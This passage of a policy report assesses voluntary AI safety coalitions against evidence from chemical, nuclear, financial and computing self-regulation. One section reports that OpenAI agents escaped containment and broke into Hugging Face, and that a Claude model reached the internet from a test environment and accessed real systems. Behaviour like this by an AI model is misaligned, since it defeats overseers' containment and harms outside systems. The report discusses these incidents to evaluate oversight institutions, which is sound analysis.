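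The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point if they found enough evidence. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers and resolved the rest by discussing them with colleagues. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

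Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues asked whether each company described its protections for weights, had an insider threat programme, and limited access to the staff who needed it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The table compares the forum's members with the rest. The weight scores for Google and Amazon are derived from the average and the other published scores.

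| Company | All commitments | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Google | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0% |
| Average of the ten non-members | 40.7% | 0% |

The forum's six members have the six highest scores and average 74.4%, about 34 points above the other companies' average. The contrast is starker on weight security, where no company outside the forum scored any points.

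The forum's members would probably have scored well without it, because it admits only companies that develop frontier models and can show a record on safety. They also have more valuable weights to protect than the other companies, some of which hardly develop models at all. Wang and colleagues themselves consider the commitment on weights a poor fit for those companies.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, mostly because they were in the forum. Removing that question would narrow the gap by only about two points, so it isn't the main explanation. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum of some kind because they belonged to NIST's consortium. Companies get these points for joining, regardless of what they do afterwards.

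Early signatories also scored higher, and all six members signed in the first round in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 36.7%, which suggests that signing early wasn't enough to produce a high score, though one company is too few to be sure.

The study also measures what companies disclose. A company that kept excellent protections secret would get zero for weight security, while one with a well-staffed policy department could score well by describing ordinary measures clearly. The forum publishes reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so it may have improved its members' disclosures more than their security.

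Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024, almost a year after the founders, which allows a possible test of whether membership has an effect. Researchers could score both companies on documents from before and after that date and compare the change with that at similar companies that never joined. Faster improvement at Amazon and Meta would strengthen the case for an effect, though two companies are a very small sample.

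The study has more encouraging evidence about another coalition, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops labels showing where an image or recording came from. Eight of the 16 companies made models that produce images, video or sound. Six of them sat on C2PA's steering committee and got full marks on labelling. The other two, Apple and Stability AI, had no role in C2PA and did not get full marks. One of the four questions was about working with other companies on standards, which gave C2PA's members a slight advantage. Still, many of the companies use labels based on C2PA's work in their products, which is a visible change in practice. It probably helps that a label is useful only if other companies can read it, whereas a company can protect its weights without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

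### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI helped found both CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum, so it had access to the best joint advice available and probably private warnings from other labs. It still failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

This failure disproves any claim that membership is enough to keep a lab's agents contained, but it is much weaker evidence about whether membership helps. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that membership cuts a lab's yearly chance of such a failure from 10% to 5% or has no effect. A failure at a member is twice as likely if membership has no effect, so the observer should raise the probability of no effect from one in two to two in three. If the possible benefit were smaller, the failure would be even less informative.

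Anthropic, which also belongs to both bodies, had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it published a notice about three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, according to the list of articles in Anthropic's *Security*. These cases make it harder to dismiss the break-in as one company's bad luck. But the members are also the companies most likely to run powerful agents in hacking tests, so they have more chances to fail than other companies. A fair comparison would count failures per test, but labs don't publish how many tests they run.

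It would be more useful to know which protection failed and whether any coalition had recommended a better one. If CoSAI's advice covered the weakness and OpenAI hadn't followed it, the problem was that the advice hadn't changed what OpenAI did. If no guide covered it, the coalitions had missed a serious risk at their own members. The forum's categories of information include model autonomy, so OpenAI could have used the private channel to warn other labs as soon as it understood what had happened, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

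### The open letter of August 2026

The closest thing to a joint response was an open letter that OpenAI published in late August. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* reported over 120 signatory companies, including Microsoft and Google. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* gave a slightly higher number and linked the letter to the breaches by unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

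The signatories agreed that current security practices will soon be inadequate, that AI can help protect vulnerable organisations, and that this requires a collective response. They called on organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority", fix their weaknesses and give each system only the access it needs. They also asked AI companies to provide tools and training to hospitals, water utilities and others that can't afford them.

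These are sensible requests, but TechRadar's account mentions no specific action that signatories must take, no deadline, no minimum contribution and no way to check what anyone has done. A company could sign and count its existing programmes as its contribution. OpenAI, for instance, was already giving approved defenders access to its models through Daybreak.

The incidents behind the letter began with AI companies failing to contain their own models, but the measures TechRadar describes are mostly meant to help other organisations defend themselves. None of them covers how a lab should isolate an agent during a test.

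Wang and colleagues recommended that voluntary commitments state exactly what a company must do, fit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public check the results. A promise to give 500 water utilities free access by a certain date, and then to publish how many flaws the utilities had fixed, would meet all three conditions. The White House accord is also voluntary, but it at least has dates, and on 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to ask each of its six signatories to name its auditor.

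## What studies of older industries found

Most AI coalitions are too new for anyone to have compared their members with similar non-members over a decade. Economists have been able to do this for US chemical companies because factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belong to the industry's voluntary programme. The nuclear, financial and computing industries also offer comparisons, but with weaker data.

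### Responsible Care and the companies that joined

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Careless companies were hurting the reputation of careful ones, so the industry's main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

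Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices, on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes set no limit on emissions. Companies had to keep reducing waste but could decide by how much, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a scheme to save office paper could have satisfied the rule. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason for the lack of expulsions was that competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

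King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions about a programme like this. Some scholars expected it to work without penalties, because managers of dirty plants would feel embarrassed in front of their peers and would learn from cleaner companies. Many economists expected it to attract the companies that most needed its good name, a problem they call adverse selection. Such a company could join and skip the costly work, since nobody checked, and could point to its membership after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds the problem of free-riding, because the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails.

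King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Large, well-known companies joined most often. So did companies whose plants were dirtier than others of the same size and type, as the adverse selection argument predicts. King and Lenox caution that members may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

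After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a stricter method that compares each company with its own earlier record. That method draws evidence only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

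The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same ten years. A member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement, but only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme doesn't explain that improvement. Lenox credited the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes.

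### Correcting for who chose to join

Dirty companies may have joined Responsible Care because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help. If so, they would have improved slowly even without the programme, and simply comparing members with non-members would make it look less effective than it was. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that affected whether a company joined but not how much a particular plant polluted.

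An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method using the chemical company Dow as an example. If local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the self-regulation programme costs the whole company less, because it has already done some of the work. Dow's Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers compared such plants with similar ones outside the programme to estimate the effect of membership itself. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, so they ran statistical checks for that.

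The later version of the paper found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found increases of only 7% to 9%, and only in some of its analyses. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

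The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave a reduction about a fifth as large, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year.

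One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. A manager who learns how to prevent explosions therefore has a strong reason to do so, even if nobody checks.

The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after Responsible Care began. Fewer accidents may explain part of this. But the industry also benefited in a way that didn't depend on cutting pollution, as critics of programmes without penalties had feared.

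### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that members would have to pass an outside audit. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that accredited auditors began visiting each company's headquarters and some of its plants in 2005, and that every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Certificates lasted three years.

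Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) published the finished study under almost the same title. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no statistically significant effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar comparison for accidents and also found no significant effect.

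| Study | Years | Plants | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Members improved more slowly, or no differently |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Membership cut accidents, by 69.3% on the higher estimate |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Certification had no clear effect on emissions |
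| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Certification had no clear effect on accidents |

The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They didn't require a particular level of emissions, so a plant with high emissions could pass if it had such a system. Certification may also have come too late to add much, because by 2002 laws covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988.

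Outside audits may still be useful despite these results. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and the two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes combine outside checks with pressure from regulators or campaigners and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care added the checks without much new pressure. King also cites a government report that credits the research with helping the programme "achieve its promise", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the later findings.

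Like the early Responsible Care program, AI coalitions have voluntary aims, few penalties and well-known members who worry about the industry's reputation. CoSAI requires even less of its sponsors, who don't have to follow its guides or report on their progress. The Frontier Model Forum is more encouraging because it screens applicants for a record on safety. Its members also outscored other companies on their White House commitments, whereas Responsible Care's members started out polluting more than their peers. But the commitments study scored companies' disclosures, while the chemical studies measured factory emissions.

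The difference between accidents and pollution also matters for AI. A bank that follows CoSAI's advice on agents protects its own data, so it has a reason to act even if nobody checks. A lab that delays a model to test whether it could help someone build a weapon bears the burden of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to others. Voluntary guidance is therefore more likely to work for the bank than for the lab.

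The White House accord could repeat the weakness of the chemical certificates. Its first standards cover the labs' internal controls, so an auditor might confirm that a lab has a procedure for containing agents without finding out whether the containment works. An auditor who tried to get an agent out of the test environment would learn more.

### Nuclear power and the threat behind peer inspection

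US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 because they feared that another accident anywhere would close every plant. One chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

INPO inspects plants with teams of about 20 people, some of whom work for other electricity companies. It then grades every plant and reports the grades at a conference of the companies' chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. An executive whose plant does badly hears the grade in front of other executives whose businesses depend on that plant. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premium, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings.

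INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its findings to the commission, which then inspected the plants and ordered one to close. Responsible Care's managers had no comparable threat against companies that ignored them.

The industry's record since then looks good. US plants produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, and by the time Taylor and Wolak wrote, there had been no major accident since Three Mile Island. High output is indirect evidence of safety, because a plant that rarely breaks down is probably better run, but output was already rising before INPO existed. Major accidents are also so rare that three decades without one can't show how much INPO reduced the risk.

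All the companies joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so simply comparing the years before and after 1979 would mix the programme's effect with that of the new rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study chemicals partly because companies in other concentrated industries tend to join such programmes all at once.

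King and Lenox give much of the credit to the regulator, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and considered it highly successful. Taylor and Wolak emphasise the companies' shared fate, and add that regulated electricity prices limited what an owner could gain by taking risks. Hausman's findings in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) conflict with the point about prices. Safety improved after regulated companies sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, whose prices were not regulated. INPO and the commission oversaw the reactors before and after the sales, so neither is an obvious explanation for the improvement.

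None of this research isolates the effect of the inspections, the insurance or the regulator. The case for backing inspectors with a regulator is the most convincing, because the commission's shutdown order is a documented example of the regulator's threat working. The case for insurance is weaker, because none of these studies measured the effect of the premiums.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission proposed a similar body for offshore drilling. *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, also called for more effective government oversight, which self-policing would supplement.

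Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. It has few leading developers, a disaster caused by one would make trouble for all of them, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR puts outside evaluators inside a lab for long periods. But AI labs compete for the same customers and have good reason to keep their methods secret, whereas electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions and lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor.

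The labs also have no regulator with the commission's power over all of them, and one lab's failure would threaten the others less than one nuclear plant's would. The threat to close the whole nuclear industry was believable because countries can get electricity from other sources. A government that relies on AI for its own work would find it harder to close every lab in response to one lab's failure.

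### FINRA's powers and its record

FINRA, which Stan described as the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, inspects US brokers, fines them and can bar people from the industry. Nearly all brokers must be members, so an expelled firm can't simply continue its business outside FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

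Nearly all brokers belong to FINRA, so its effect is hard to measure because there are hardly any comparable non-members. Counts of fines and expulsions show that it uses its powers, but a rise in fines could mean either more misconduct or better detection.

Critics of self-regulation cite the history of financial crises. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The 2008 crisis doesn't clearly support either side, however. Taylor and Wolak trace much of the damage to mortgage companies and large banks that government agencies supervised directly. They also argue that the financial industry lacks the nuclear industry's sense of shared fate, because governments consider finance too important to shut down.

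Giving an AI body similar powers would raise legal questions. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that government lacks the capacity to detect the risks of advanced models, which is a reason to use a private body. His paper also examines whether delegating power to one would survive a constitutional challenge, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

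The planned authority would lack both FINRA's supervisor and its compulsory membership. Unless that changes, Responsible Care is the closer comparison.

### Consortia alongside formal standards bodies

The best evidence on working in several forums at once comes from computing. Computing companies often form consortia to agree on a direction before a formal body such as ISO chooses a standard. In *Standards, consortia, and innovation*, Baron, Ménière and Pohlmann (2014) studied how joining a consortium changes a company's inventive work.

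In their model, whether companies invest too little or too much in a standard depends on who gains from it. Let v be the profit the standard brings the whole industry, r the share patent holders collect as royalties, and C the total companies spend on research for it. If rv is less than C, companies invest too little, because much of the benefit goes to everyone who uses the standard. If rv is more than C, they race to own the patents and invest too much. For example, if a standard is worth $100 million and royalties take 10%, patent holders collect $10 million. Companies would then be investing too little if they spent $15 million on research, and too much if they spent $6 million.

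Members of a consortium learn what the standard is likely to require, so fewer of their inventions go unused. They may then file fewer patents, because they can skip those with no hope of being used in the standard, or file more, because each attempt is more likely to be worthwhile.

Baron, Ménière and Pohlmann's 2012 working paper, *Joint innovation in ICT standards*, covers 578 standards, 242 companies and 21 consortia between 1992 and 2009. The researchers had no figures for what each company spent on a given standard, so they counted patent applications in the relevant field instead. They treated the presence of companies that only do research, and so depend on royalties, as a sign of a race.

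Companies usually filed more patents after joining. The estimated effect was positive in about 92% of the cases, but it shrank or reversed where competition for patents was strongest. The published version reports the same pattern. Companies outside the consortia showed no clear response when more of their competitors joined. A company may join just as it becomes more interested in a technology, which would raise its filings anyway. The researchers tried to rule this out by controlling for sales and expected profits, and the increase remained.

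AI security guides earn no royalties, so the model predicts too little investment in them. Consortia raised their members' contributions under those conditions. However, an engineer who improves a CoSAI guide helps competitors as much as their own employer, whereas a patent gives its owner something to sell. The study also compares companies inside a consortium with companies outside it, so it doesn't show whether a fifth body working on agent security adds anything to the first four.

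Most of the consortia in the study contributed their work to a formal standard, which few AI security groups have done yet. ISO can approve an outside group's specification within six to nine months through its fast track, compared with the usual 18 to 36. If several AI groups agreed on a text and used that route, their experts would not have to write it again for ISO.

### Information sharing without a comparison group

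Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) have exchanged warnings about attacks since the late 1990s, but there seems to be no published study that compares breaches at members with breaches at similar organisations outside. Surveys can measure whether members like the service but not whether it prevents attacks, because companies that join probably already cared more about security.

The chemical studies were possible because the law made every large plant report its emissions. King and Lenox warned that research like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Most companies can keep a failed attack secret, and ISACs promise confidentiality to those that do report.

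Health care might allow a reasonable test. US hospitals must report large breaches of patient data to the government, which publishes the reports. A researcher who knew when each hospital joined its sector's ISAC could compare the change in its reported breaches after joining with the change over the same period at hospitals that joined later. The ISAC's warnings might help members detect more breaches and so make them look worse at first, much as careful chemical companies may have looked dirtier. Measuring how long attackers stayed undetected would help with that problem.

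Like an ISAC, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange is confidential and reporting is voluntary, but its six members are too few for this kind of statistical comparison.

### Whether AI moves too fast for these comparisons

Lessons from chemical plants and reactors may not transfer to AI, because AI changes so quickly. Responsible Care took 13 years to announce outside audits, while AI companies can replace their main products several times in one year. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) recommends learning from older industries, but warns that a standard tied to one kind of AI system may soon be useless. One of its case studies is the US workplace safety agency, whose rules can take 10 to 12 years to write. Its cybersecurity case study suggests updating standards in small steps.

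The objection is a good reason not to copy the old procedures. A three-year certificate makes little sense for an agent when the protocol it uses can change twice in nine months. But the objection is weaker against the findings about incentives. However often its products change, a company can benefit from a coalition's reputation without doing the work, and outsiders will believe it is doing the work for as long as they can't check.

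The speed of AI development could make free-riding worse. A chemical company that spent an extra month on a safety review lost a month's production at one plant, whereas an AI lab that does the same may lose customers to a rival's newer model. Outsiders' knowledge also goes out of date sooner when the technology changes fast, so a regulator or auditor needs more experts to keep up, and the coalitions want the same people.
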